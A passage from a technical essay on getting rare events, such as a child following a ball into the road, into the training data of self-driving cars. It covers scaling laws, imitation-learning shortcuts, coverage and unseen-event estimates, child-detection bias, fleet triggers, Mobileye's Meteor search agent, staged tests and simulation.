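| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | Language, above a floor | 0.28 | 14 million times |
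| Naumann and colleagues | Driving, above a floor | 0.396 | 110,000 times |

None of the measured driving exponents supports the figure of 0.1, but the NVIDIA exponent applies only to the part of the error above the floor, and the floor is 54% of the error at 16 hours. Even unlimited data would not have halved that model's error. Naumann and colleagues estimate that after 8,192 hours, a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000, or 33 times the data they had. Their forecasts had tended to be too optimistic. However, a larger network reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours, so at least part of the limit lay in the network rather than the data.

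The larger numbers in the table are also better read as arithmetic than as predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a description of only the measured range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. The two driving studies each cover a range of about 500-fold or less, so neither can show what would happen with a million times the data, let alone 10²⁰ times.

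Mobileye has a commercial interest in the pessimistic answer because it promotes a rival approach called Meteor, an AI agent that looks for types of scene in which a model fails so that engineers can retrain the model on them. The driving studies also found diminishing returns, so the direction of Mobileye's argument holds up, but the figure of 10²⁰ does not.

More fundamentally, all of these exponents describe average error over mostly ordinary driving, which makes them a weak guide to the ball example. In the NVIDIA data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes. Errors in lane changes fell more slowly than errors in lane keeping, and towards a higher minimum. Even lane changes are far more common than children running into the road.

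Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing rare events directly. In a set of 2 million clips, they raised the number showing one rare manoeuvre, moving from a side road onto a main road, from 643 to 2,569 while keeping the total the same. The error on that manoeuvre fell by 23%. According to their formula, quadrupling the whole dataset would also cut the average error by 23%, but it would take 6 million extra clips instead of about 1,900. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for a single manoeuvre and the other is an average, but the gap is about 3,000-fold, so even a large error would not close it.

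### What imitation leaves out

The slow progress matters more because a car does not always learn the right response from a recording of a ball. Learning by imitation has several faults that more data does not fix.

One problem is that a recording shows only one action, even when several would have been correct. If a ball is lying in the lane, one driver may pass it on the left and another on the right. A network that outputs a single path and is trained to minimize its average distance from the recorded paths may score best by going between the two, straight over the ball.

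Another fault is shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on something that usually accompanies the right action instead of the reason for that action. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a network that decides whether to stop or go by watching surrounding drivers. This works in most recordings because the other drivers have seen the red light or the pedestrian. It fails on a quiet residential street, where the car may be the first to reach the ball and have no other driver to copy.

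Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found signs of this dependence. They trained models on Waymo's public driving data and then removed the surrounding vehicles from the test scenes. The models left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving alone ought to be easier. More training data reduced the drop in performance but didn't eliminate it.

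The same researchers trained simple classifiers to read a network's predictions of other vehicles' positions from its internal activity. In these readings, the vehicle about to be hit stood out clearly only in the last second before a collision. At 25 mph a car travels 11 metres in that time, but it needs 14.5 metres to stop on the assumptions of the previous section. When the researchers changed the network's internal prediction by hand, the planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the model trained by imitation, which suggests that the planning could often respond but the prediction came too late.

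Shortcuts can also come from irrelevant detail. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, tested a planner that received an overhead view of the scene divided into 10,000 cells. It attended to scattered distant cells and sometimes almost ignored oncoming traffic. When they cut off the sides of the view and merged the rest into 375 patches, the success rate on simulated test routes rose from 36% to 57%. The average distance from the correct path hardly changed, falling from 1.45 metres to 1.43. An engineer who looked only at that distance would have missed the improvement, and presumably the original fault too.

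The loss also doesn't reflect what might have happened. If a driver held 25 mph past a ball and no child came, that driver's path counts as the correct answer, just as the path of a driver who slowed down does.

How much data the network needs therefore depends on how the recorded drivers behave. Suppose, for illustration, that one clip in 100,000 shows a ball and that a child follows one ball in 100. If most drivers slow down for the ball, the network can learn from every clip that shows one, and with *d* = 1,000 the formula gives a requirement of 10 million clips. If most drivers wait until they see a child, only the one clip in 10 million that shows a child contains a correction, and the requirement rises to 100 billion. Even those clips would mostly teach the network to brake for a visible child. They wouldn't teach it to slow down earlier, which would bring most of the benefit.

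### The case for more miles

The argument for scale begins with what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more data and computing power have historically tended to beat methods into which people build their own knowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept this observation and call scaling necessary but not sufficient.

The best evidence from driving comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The study used about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, more than 50 times as much as the largest NVIDIA dataset. The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how everyone in a scene would move, then adapted the models to drive a car in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. A run counted as a failure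 if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human had. The number of failures fell steadily as computing power, data and model size grew together.

Studies smaller than Waymo's had found that better scores on recordings did not carry over to driving. In the NVIDIA study, the distance a simulated car could drive before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and stayed at around a kilometre. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, safety scores rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. The Waymo result suggests that neither the plateau nor the slowdown is inevitable.

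The failures of Waymo's models in simulation also levelled off towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the overall floor on failures came mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models, all of which engineers can change. They chose interesting, varied scenarios for the simulations, so the test covered more than driving on empty roads. But success still meant driving much as the human had, so a car that copied a driver who held speed past a ball would have passed.

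The type of planner may cause some of the diminishing returns. Holtz and colleagues compared a planner that outputs one answer with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible plans. The single-answer planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate with each doubling of the data, up to the largest dataset. With more data, the diffusion planner also learned new skills, such as making way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. This is strong evidence that letting a network represent several correct answers makes data more useful, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary miles because the training routes were built around difficult scenarios, and rare ones appeared more often than they otherwise would have.

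Scale may also help a network combine things it has learned separately. Zheng and colleagues left two types of situation out of the training data: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. Trained on 50,000 clips, the model did noticeably worse on these than on similar situations it had seen. With 2 million, the gap had nearly closed, and the model did better on the highway manoeuvre than on some situations from its training. It had learned to drive fast and to steer around obstacles at low speed, and it combined the two. A supporter of scale could hope for the same with balls, children and parked cars, but the ball requires the network to infer a child it can't see, while the highway manoeuvre combines two skills that rely on what it can see.

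Engineers can also get more out of each mile. In the Waymo study, the models learned something about how to drive the car itself from the movements of other road users. Ten miles of watching another vehicle were as useful as two to three miles of human driving in the Waymo, and a busy street contains many vehicles to watch. A network that learns to predict future images as well as a path gets far more feedback from each clip, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that this increases the benefit of additional data. For models that generate driving video, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that repeated passes over the same recordings worked about as well as fresh ones, although repetition can't add a ball that was never recorded.

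Tesla has made the largest bet on scale, relying on billions of miles driven by its customers. The formula from Mobileye's executives gives a rough idea of what a system could learn from that much driving. Baniodeh and colleagues cut 5.6 million miles into 541 million overlapping training examples, or about 97 per mile. At that rate, a billion miles would yield about 10¹¹ examples. With *d* = 1,000, this is enough to learn an event that appears in one example in 10 million, or about one example per 100,000 miles. The calculation is generous, since overlapping examples are not independent, but it shows that billions of miles can cover events that no small test fleet could learn. An event ten times rarer, however, would need 100 times as many miles, or 100 billion.

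Engineers don't have to train on everything a large fleet records, though. Liu and Feng point to Tesla's "shadow mode", which picks out unusual moments by comparing what the software would have done with what the driver did, although they found no published details of how well it works. In the case above, a billion miles would contain 100 billion examples, about 10,000 of them showing the event. If engineers could find those 10,000, they could give them far more weight in training than their one-in-10-million share of the data.

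## Finding the gaps and collecting rare events from real roads

Engineers know to look for a child following a ball into the road, so they can search a billion miles of recorded driving for it. They can't search for most other rare events because they don't know what to look for, so they first have to find out what the training data lacks. They can check the recordings against a list of scenarios, group the system's failures, and estimate how much of what can happen on the road nobody has seen yet.

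### Checking a list of scenarios

To find gaps, engineers start with the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the maker approves the car. They divide it into scenarios, such as "child runs out between parked cars", and count the recordings of each. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset contains the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in the domain. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) automates the count with small programs that each detect one feature of a recording and together sort it into a scenario class.

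Measured coverage depends heavily on how finely the list divides road scenarios. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, collected more than 200,000 scenarios from motorway recordings and showed that 100% coverage is achievable under certain conditions, but they used only ten categories. A list with the single entry "ball followed by child" is fully covered after one clip. Suppose the engineer splits that entry by side of the road (two), light (day, dusk or dark), surface (dry or wet), parked cars (on one side or both) and delay between ball and child (five values). She then has 120 combinations to fill, and most will be empty.

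A list also can't contain what nobody thought of. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes this objection to methods that describe scenarios with hand-made tags, and describes an alternative that treats scenarios as draws from an urn. The engineer has to choose for herself what share of unusual events an unknown type might make up. She then calculates how many events she must log to be fairly sure of having met it. For a type that makes up one in 1,000 unusual events, about 3,000 events give a 95% chance of at least one example. For one in 100,000, she needs about 300,000.

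### Grouping failures

A company can also start from what went wrong by collecting collisions, near misses, safety-driver takeovers, and clips in which the planned path was far from the recorded one. Engineers then sort these by probable cause, because failures that look different may share one. For example, if a car keeps its speed as it passes a ball, a dog without its owner and an empty pushchair, all three failures may occur because it never predicts that someone will follow.

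This method misses failures that leave no trace. If a car passes a ball at 25 mph and no child comes, there is no collision and probably no takeover. If the human driver in the recording also held 25 mph, the planned path also matches the recorded one.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The size of the remaining gap is a problem for statistics. The standard answer goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Suppose a company has logged *N* unusual events and sorted them by type, and that *f₁* types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

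*f₁* / *N*

If 1,200 of 10,000 logged events are of types seen only once, about 12% of the next ones will be of new types.

Of the 10,000 events in the log, 1,200 are of a type that appears in none of the other 9,999, so 12% of the events would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next event should likewise have about a 12% chance of being a type not yet in the log.

The same idea works for types that have occurred too rarely to learn from. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly *k* times. That chance is about (*k* + 1) × *f* / *N*, where *f* is the number of types seen *k* + 1 times. If 400 types in the log have occurred exactly twice, about 8% of the next events will be of types seen once so far. Adding the 12% for unseen types, about a fifth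 of the next events will be of types for which the company has at most one clip. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds a similar measure for machine-learning systems in use, with a threshold for how many examples are enough.

The estimate assumes that the events are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *NOVA* (2026), which applies it to discoveries made by AI, gives an error of order 1/√*N* under that assumption. For 10,000 events that is about one percentage point, perhaps a few. On real roads the assumption fails in at least two ways:

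- A fleet drives past the same roadworks again and again. If 4,000 of the 10,000 events are repeat sightings, removing them leaves 1,200 out of 6,000, and the estimate rises from 12% to 20%.
- The distribution changes when the company enters a new city, or when winter comes. An estimate from Phoenix in July is of little use for Boston in January.

The estimate also depends on how the engineer sorts events into types. If balls, bags and branches are all filed as "object in road", fewer types occur only once and the estimate falls, although the car is no better prepared. Sensor glitches logged as unusual events raise the estimate, since many are one of a kind. The estimate also covers only logged events, so if the recording software ignores balls, engineers can't calculate from the log how many there were.

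A new kind of carnival float counts as much toward the 12% as the first child behind a ball, so the figure measures novelty rather than danger. It is most useful when tracked over time. If it stays at 12% while the log doubles, the company is still far from having seen most of what its cars will encounter.

### Are children missing from the data?

Researchers have directly measured part of the gap in the ball-and-child example. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detection software of the time was clearly worse at detecting children than adults. In the largest early test, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the ages of 20,115 pedestrians in test images from public driving datasets. Only 591, about 3%, were children. That is a small share, even considering that children spend less time beside traffic than adults do.

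Li and colleagues then ran eight widely studied detectors on the images. On average, the detectors missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. Each detector was tested on four sets of images, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. At night, the detectors missed an average of 63% of children and 38% of adults, though the figure for children is based on only about 70 children. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector for adults, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children.

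A shortage of training examples may not be the main reason detectors miss children. Li and colleagues point out that children fill fewer pixels than adults, and that detectors struggle with small objects. More pictures of children would only partly solve that problem. Their test was easier than the ball-and-child scenario, because they labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) still lists partly hidden pedestrians, including children behind vehicles, as a critical failure mode.

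Newer results come mostly from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 city driving scenes that labels children separately. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) pointed out that the dataset's standard benchmark merges children with adults and other groups into "pedestrian", so adults dominate the score. The paper scored children separately, and detectors retrained in the ordinary way reached an average precision of 0.1 out of 100. Average precision rises when a detector finds more of the objects in a class and raises fewer false alarms.

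Scores have improved a great deal since then but are still poor. In *FOMO-3D* (2026), Yang, Tu and colleagues added two large image models, trained on vast amounts of other data, to a detector that uses cameras and lidar. The combined system scored 29.8 on children and 90.7 on adults, while the two earlier methods they compared it with scored 5.3 and 8.8 on children. A version of one of those methods had already reached 32.1 on children in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), so progress on children may have stalled. *SemLT3D* (2026), which uses only cameras, scored 62 on the most common classes and 21 on the rarest.

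These scores are less alarming than the 2023 miss rates because they also penalize a detector that finds a child but labels her "adult", even though the car has still detected a person. The 2023 paper suggests that a small child near the camera looks much like a tall adult further away, and *SemLT3D* lists adults, children and construction workers as commonly confused classes. A car that mislabels a child as an adult will still brake for her, but it may be less likely to predict that she will run.

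The wrong label also makes it harder to collect data, since an engineer who searches her logs for children will find only those the software recognised as children. Many public datasets don't label children at all. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) reports that two widely used sets of pedestrian video, PIE and JAAD, don't mark children, and that its researchers found only one public dataset that marks children, elderly people and wheelchair users. The slow models can help add labels. *FOMO-3D* can't run in real time, but Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings afterwards, when speed hardly matters.

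The public evidence shows that a good overall pedestrian score can hide a poor one for children, so any developer should measure the two separately. This evidence doesn't cover the private data or current software of companies such as Waymo, which says its car in Santa Monica detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge.

### Recording triggers and shadow mode

A car's cameras produce far more video than the car can upload, so its software keeps the last few seconds in memory and saves them only when a trigger fires. Typical triggers are hard braking, a safety driver taking over, and a short time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it.

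Triggers like these find near misses easily, but they are badly suited to a ball. If a ball enters the lane 40 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph and leaves it two seconds later, the car is still 17.6 metres away and the time to collision never falls below 1.57 seconds, so a trigger set at 1.5 seconds records nothing. No time to collision can be calculated for the child, who is still hidden. A hard-braking trigger is hardly better, because the right response is to slow from 25 to 17 mph, which takes about 3.2 m/s² even when time is short. A trigger set at 4 m/s² would record the drivers who reacted late and miss those who slowed correctly.

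In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against fixed thresholds. Measures that rely on them usually consider only two vehicles at a time and work poorly when road users are hidden or several are reacting to one another. The paper instead proposes a network that uses a map and the recent movements of everyone in a scene to predict how risky the next few seconds will be. On one dataset, it would rank a hazardous scene above an ordinary one about 79% of the time, which is good enough for choosing what people should review first. But the network only uses data on road users that sensors have already tracked, so its prediction would still leave out a child hidden behind a van.

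Tesla's shadow mode compares the software's plan with what the driver did and saves any moment when the two disagree, so it doesn't need a definition of danger. A ball in the road can lead to four outcomes.

| | Software would slow down | Software would hold speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver slows down** | Agreement, nothing saved | Saved: the software missed the clue |
| **Driver holds speed** | Saved: looks like a false alarm | Agreement, nothing saved |

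Shadow mode runs the driving software without letting it control the car, and flags moments when its choice differs from the driver's. When a ball rolls into the road, the most useful clip is one where the driver slows down and the software would not have, because it shows both the gap and the right response. If neither slows down, the gap is just as serious, but shadow mode can't find it because there is no disagreement to flag. If the software would slow down but the driver doesn't, engineers who treat the driver as correct will train the software out of a good habit.

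The driver's actions and the software's choices also differ for trivial reasons, such as a lane preference, so somebody has to filter the results. The method adds no danger on the road because the software doesn't control the car. But it needs a human driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have, and it depends on private cars uploading video of streets and the people in them.

### Searching the archive with language models

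A vision-language model can search archived recordings by meaning. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset of 4,021 clips. The company combined rules with a language model and sorted the results into 11 categories, including pedestrians, cyclists and foreign objects such as animals or furniture. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

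The search reduced the human work about a thousandfold. The 30% measures how often the search was right about what it kept, but not how many rare events it missed in the other 6.38 million miles. To estimate that, someone would have to watch a random sample of the rejected driving, and even a large sample would probably contain no event as rare as a child following a ball.

The search also needs a rule for what to keep. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios chosen for rarity. Besides filtering for accidents, road closures and bad weather, the paper ranks types of driving by frequency in nuScenes and counts as long-tail any outside the most common 80%, which includes all driving at night.

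In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the car's behaviour instead. They cut driving logs from the robotaxi developer Motional into 30-second clips and gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro one front-camera frame per second. They used the model to describe the scene and the car's behaviour in each clip, list anything unusual, assess whether it had changed what the car did, and give a score from 1 to 10.

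| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving |
| 3–4 | Something unusual is present, but it makes no real difference to the car's behaviour or safety margin |
| 5–6 | Something unusual makes the car slow, yield, stop or keep a larger distance |
| 7–8 | The car has to manage a raised risk, for example by braking hard |
| 9–10 | Extremely rare, with a collision imminent or a highly unusual hazard |

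Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 82% of them. Huang and colleagues built a dataset of 20,000 clips from more than 100,000 candidates. Each clip is 20 seconds long and centred on the moment when the car had to decide. Only 0.4% of the clips in the dataset, about 80, are in the top range.

This rule would discard a ball that the driver ignored. If no child follows, the clip shows an unusual object and a car that carries on as before, which would score 3 or 4. The model might fail to detect the ball anyway. A ball rolling at 3.5 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in one second, so it may be in the lane in only one of the 30 frames.

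Discarding that clip is sensible for imitation learning, since a network would only copy the driver's mistake. The rule also excludes thousands of clips in which something odd stood harmlessly on the pavement. For diagnosis, however, the rule has a serious flaw. If software was driving, the discarded clips include every time it failed to react to a clue but no harm resulted, and engineers most need to find those failures.

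The remedy is to keep clips of bad driving in a separate store and add the right response by hand, so that they can still show what the driver should have done. Experts did similar work for part of Waymo's dataset. They rated three possible paths for the next five seconds on a scale from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three had to score above 6.

### How Mobileye's Meteor works

Mobileye's AI agent Meteor joins the search to the diagnosis. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a game in which the driving model tries to reduce its errors while Meteor looks for the type of scene on which they are worst. In their notation the goal is

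min over *θ*, max over *s*, of E[loss on variations of *s*]

where *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers, *s* for a scenario that Meteor can name in words, and E for the average over many variations of that scenario. Ordinary training lowers the average over all driving, but here the worst scenario counts for everything. Averaging within the scenario guards against chasing a single mislabelled clip.

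Meteor works from an index of millions of hours of driving. For every clip, a vision-language model has written a description of about 120 words, scored features such as visibility and rarity, and recorded the weather, time of day and type of road. The index also stores each clip, frame and object as a list of numbers, so that similar scenes can be found quickly. The search then runs in five steps:

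1. **Failure.** Meteor picks out a clip on which the current model did badly.
2. **Hypothesis.** It proposes a cause in words. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it recognises a person.
3. **Query.** It writes searches that should find more cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
4. **Retrieval.** It runs the searches, re-ranks the results and selects the most informative clips.
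5. **Reproducibility check.** It tests the driving model on those clips. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and passes the clips on for training.

A second hypothesis in Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) is that the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road, which could easily apply to a ball. The failure might be a clip in which the driver slowed to 17 mph near a ball while the model planned to stay at 25 mph. Meteor might then produce the hypothesis that the model ignores small objects coming out from between parked cars, search for clips of balls, toys and scooters, and test the model on them.

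The reproducibility check is the best part of the design because it separates a real weakness from one odd frame. But it is weaker evidence for why the model fails than for the failure itself. Half-hidden pedestrians at night are difficult for many reasons, so clips of them will have a high loss whether or not the stated hypothesis is right. A fairer test would compare streets with a ball against similar streets without one.

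Meteor also starts from a failure that a person or system has noticed, so a ball that neither the driver nor the model reacted to never triggers a search. It deliberately excludes what Mobileye calls "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they will hardly recur, but a child following a ball is not one of them. Mobileye says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, which gives Meteor plenty to search, and it generates artificial variations when real clips run out. Mobileye doesn't report in either of its two accounts how many failures Meteor has found or how much the retraining helped.

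### Crash footage and cameras outside the car

A company's own fleet may never record some very rare or harmful events, but dashcam videos posted online show many crashes and near misses from around the world. These videos usually come from a single camera with unknown settings and no lidar, so it is hard to recover exact distances and speeds. They also overrepresent dramatic events. People rarely post a video of a ball rolling into the road with no child behind it, so the videos can't show how likely a child is to follow a ball.

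Properly measured crash data is scarce. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents the TUM Traffic Accident dataset, recorded by four roadside cameras and lidars on a motorway near Munich. The researchers processed 128 days of recordings and counted 831,969 vehicles, including 3,748 stopped in a driving lane. The dataset contains ten crashes and has 48,144 frames in which every vehicle is labeled. The researchers' automatic accident-detection rule finds only rear-end collisions. The paper also mentions a larger dataset, DeepAccident, but its 691 crashes are simulations based on official crash reports.

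Children rarely play with balls near motorways, but a similar installation beside a playground could record them for months. From a height, it might record the child behind the parked van before any driver could see her. Engineers could use the recordings to learn how long after the ball a child appears and how fast she runs. But a car never has that elevated view, so they would have to reconstruct the scene from the driver's position before they could train a network to respond to it.

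Outside cameras can also catch failures that the car doesn't register. In Austin, Texas, every school bus carries cameras that film drivers who pass it while its red lights flash. A contractor's staff filter the footage, and the school district's police decide which cases are violations. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Four of the violation dates came after a software update meant to solve the problem. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. A car that fails to recognize that it must stop for a bus neither brakes hard nor comes close to hitting anything, so nothing sets off the usual triggers.

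All of these cameras film people who never agreed to it, and the most valuable clips show identifiable children near their homes and schools. Blurring faces helps, but it can remove useful clues, such as whether a child has looked at the car. Companies may also use what they observe for purposes other than training. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Those teenagers were passengers and knew whose car they were in, whereas a child chasing a ball past a robotaxi has no such relationship with the company. A developer can reduce the privacy problem by deleting ordinary footage quickly, but then it can't search that footage for events it later realizes are missing from its training data.

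### Staging the event

The surest way to get footage of a ball followed by a child is to stage it on a closed road with a dummy. The crew can choose the speed, distance and delay, repeat the run exactly, and include runs in which the car hits the dummy, which nobody could ethically collect with a real child. According to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*, the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's driving software, has staged demonstrations in which a Tesla Model Y did not respond to a school bus's signals and struck child dummies. Because the group chooses the conditions, such demonstrations can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

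Staging also works for objects. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the school district to collect data on school buses' light patterns in various conditions. Staging fills a gap quickly once somebody has found it, but it can't reveal unknown gaps because the crew stages only what it has already imagined.

The main danger of training on staged scenes is that the network learns details of the staging. A dummy on a rail doesn't hesitate, stumble or look round, and a test track has few front gardens. If every staged ball comes with the same dummy and the same three parked cars, the network may learn to slow down for those cars. Using live actors and real streets would reduce this problem, but someone could be hit, which is the risk the dummy was meant to avoid.

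### How many miles for 1,000 clips?

Nobody seems to have published how often a child follows a ball into the road in front of a car, so the rates used here are assumptions. If a car encounters a ball in the road once every 10,000 miles, which is a little more than once a year for a typical American driver, and a child follows one ball in 100, then a car encounters a child following a ball once every million miles. Collecting 1,000 clips of this would take a billion miles of driving.

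| Source of driving | Miles | Balls followed by a child |
|---|---|---|
| The logs in Waymo's search trial | 6.4 million | 6 |
| 3,000 robotaxis for a year, at 200 miles a day each | 219 million | 219 |
| 8 million private cars for one day, at 30 miles each | 240 million | 240 |

The robotaxis would need about four and a half years, and the private cars about four days. This difference is the strongest practical argument for a large customer fleet. But both estimates hold only if every event reaches the archive and the search finds it. If triggers and search together catch only one event in 50, the private cars need seven months and the robotaxis more than two centuries. Improving the trigger may help more than adding cars.

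The engineer can save most of those miles by collecting clips of balls instead of clips of children, provided that the recorded drivers slowed down or someone has corrected the paths. At the assumed rate, recording 1,000 balls would take 10 million miles, which 3,000 robotaxis would cover in 17 days. She would still want some clips with children, to learn how soon they appear after the ball and to test whether the car had slowed enough.

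Even 1,000 clips of a ball and a child would leave gaps, because children mostly play outside in dry weather and daylight. An even spread over the 120 combinations in the engineer's list would give about eight clips for each. But if one event in 50 happens on a wet road after dark, the billion miles contain only 20 of them. The list has 20 combinations of side, parked cars and delay for those conditions, which leaves an average of one clip for each.

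## Creating rare events in simulation

Under the previous section's assumptions, a billion miles of driving would yield only about 20 clips of a child following a ball on a wet road after dark. In a simulator, an engineer can produce that scene as often as she likes without endangering a real child. A driving simulator is a program that calculates how a scene develops and passes the result to the driving software, either as a list of positions or as artificial camera and lidar data.

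Simulation methods differ mainly in how much of the scene is invented. An engineer can change one detail of a real recording or have a neural network generate the whole street from a one-sentence description. Inventing more gives her more freedom but less evidence that a real street would look or behave like the simulated one.

### Changing one detail of a recording

The method that requires the fewest invented details is to take a recording of a real residential street and add a ball. The engineer chooses the ball's path and leaves everything else unchanged. If the driving software takes a list of positions as input, the engineer only has to add an entry for the ball. If it takes camera images, the engineer has to add the ball to every frame with the right size, lighting and shadow.

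*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Dream4Drive, a method for adding objects to real driving video. For each frame, the software estimates how far away every surface is, which way it faces and where its edges lie. It then places a 3D model of the new object in the scene and works out how the object would look from each of the car's six cameras. A video-generating network trained on real driving footage blends the object into the video. Because the engineer chose the object's position, she has an exact label for it.

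An edited recording can be unrealistic because the other road users still move as they did in the original drive. If the real driver held 25 mph and the simulated car slows to 17 mph for the ball, a recorded car 15 metres behind will drive through the simulated car about five seconds after the ball appears. The engineer can replace the recorded driver with a program that brakes when the gap shrinks, but then she is inventing that driver's behaviour too, and may get it wrong.

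Adding a ball to the scene also makes the recorded path wrong. The street was empty when the real driver held 25 mph, so that speed was fine. With the ball added, the same path teaches the network to ignore balls, so the engineer has to replace it with one in which the car slows down.

### Scripting the scene

To script a scenario, the engineer builds the street herself in a simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program that works much like a driving game. She specifies what each road user does and leaves some of the numbers adjustable. A simple version of the ball-and-child scenario might have these parameters.

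| Parameter | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Ball speed | 1 to 6 m/s, in steps of 1 | 6 |
| Delay between ball and child | 0.5 to 5 seconds, in steps of 0.5 | 10 |
| Child's speed | 1 to 5 m/s, in steps of 1 | 5 |
| Parked cars | Arrangements from an empty kerb to an unbroken row with a van | 8 |
| Light | Day, dusk, street lamps, darkness | 4 |
| Car's speed | 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph | 4 |

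Multiplying the last column gives 38,400 combinations. If each run lasts 20 seconds, they add up to 213 hours of driving, which one simulator running in real time could finish in nine days.

But the table leaves out many variables. Suppose the engineer adds ten distances at which the ball appears, two road surfaces, two sides of the street, five gaps to the car behind, ten children who differ in size and clothing, and five kinds of ball. There would then be 10,000 times as many runs, for a total of 384 million, or about 243 years of driving. Running them all on a thousand simulators would take three months, and she would have to repeat them for each new version of the software.

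The engineer also needs runs in which no child follows the ball. In these runs the delay and the child's speed no longer apply, so the original table gives only 768 combinations. The full set therefore contains 50 runs with a child for each run without one, although on the earlier assumption a child follows only one ball in 100. A network trained on that set would learn that a child almost always follows a ball, and would stop hard for every ball. With the harm figures used earlier, a hard stop is the best choice only if the chance of a child exceeds about 1 in 50. The engineer should therefore repeat the childless runs many times with small changes, or give them more weight in training. She should also include runs with plastic bags, balls that roll along the pavement, and children who stop at the kerb.

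A script specifies everything in the scenario, but none of it comes from data unless the engineer bases her parameter ranges on measurements. The scripted child usually runs in a straight line at constant speed, whereas a real child might hesitate, trip over the kerb or turn back for a shoe.

Simulated scenes also need examples of correct driving for the network to learn from. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used an AI driver called Think2Drive to supply them for a large set of difficult scenes in CARLA. Think2Drive learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, and it receives the exact position of every road user from the simulator. This makes it a good driver but a questionable teacher for the ball and the child. It would presumably receive the position of a child hidden behind the van, so it could slow down only when a child was there. The network that learns from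 it has only the camera images, which look the same with or without a child until the child steps out. A better teacher would use only what the car's sensors could detect.

### Searching for a failure

The engineer would learn very little from most of the 384 million runs, because the car either stops with room to spare or has already gone past. Suppose a ball enters the lane 30 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, and a child then steps into the lane at the same spot. As before, the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 7 m/s². The table compares a car that ignores the ball with one that brakes gently to 17 mph and then holds that speed.

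| Delay between ball and child | Car that ignores the ball | Car that slows to 17 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | stops in time | stops in time |
| 1.5 s | hits at 9 mph | stops in time |
| 2.0 s | hits at 22 mph | stops in time |
| 2.5 s | hits at 25 mph | hits at 7 mph |
| 3.0 s | has passed | hits at 17 mph |
| 3.5 s | has passed | has passed |

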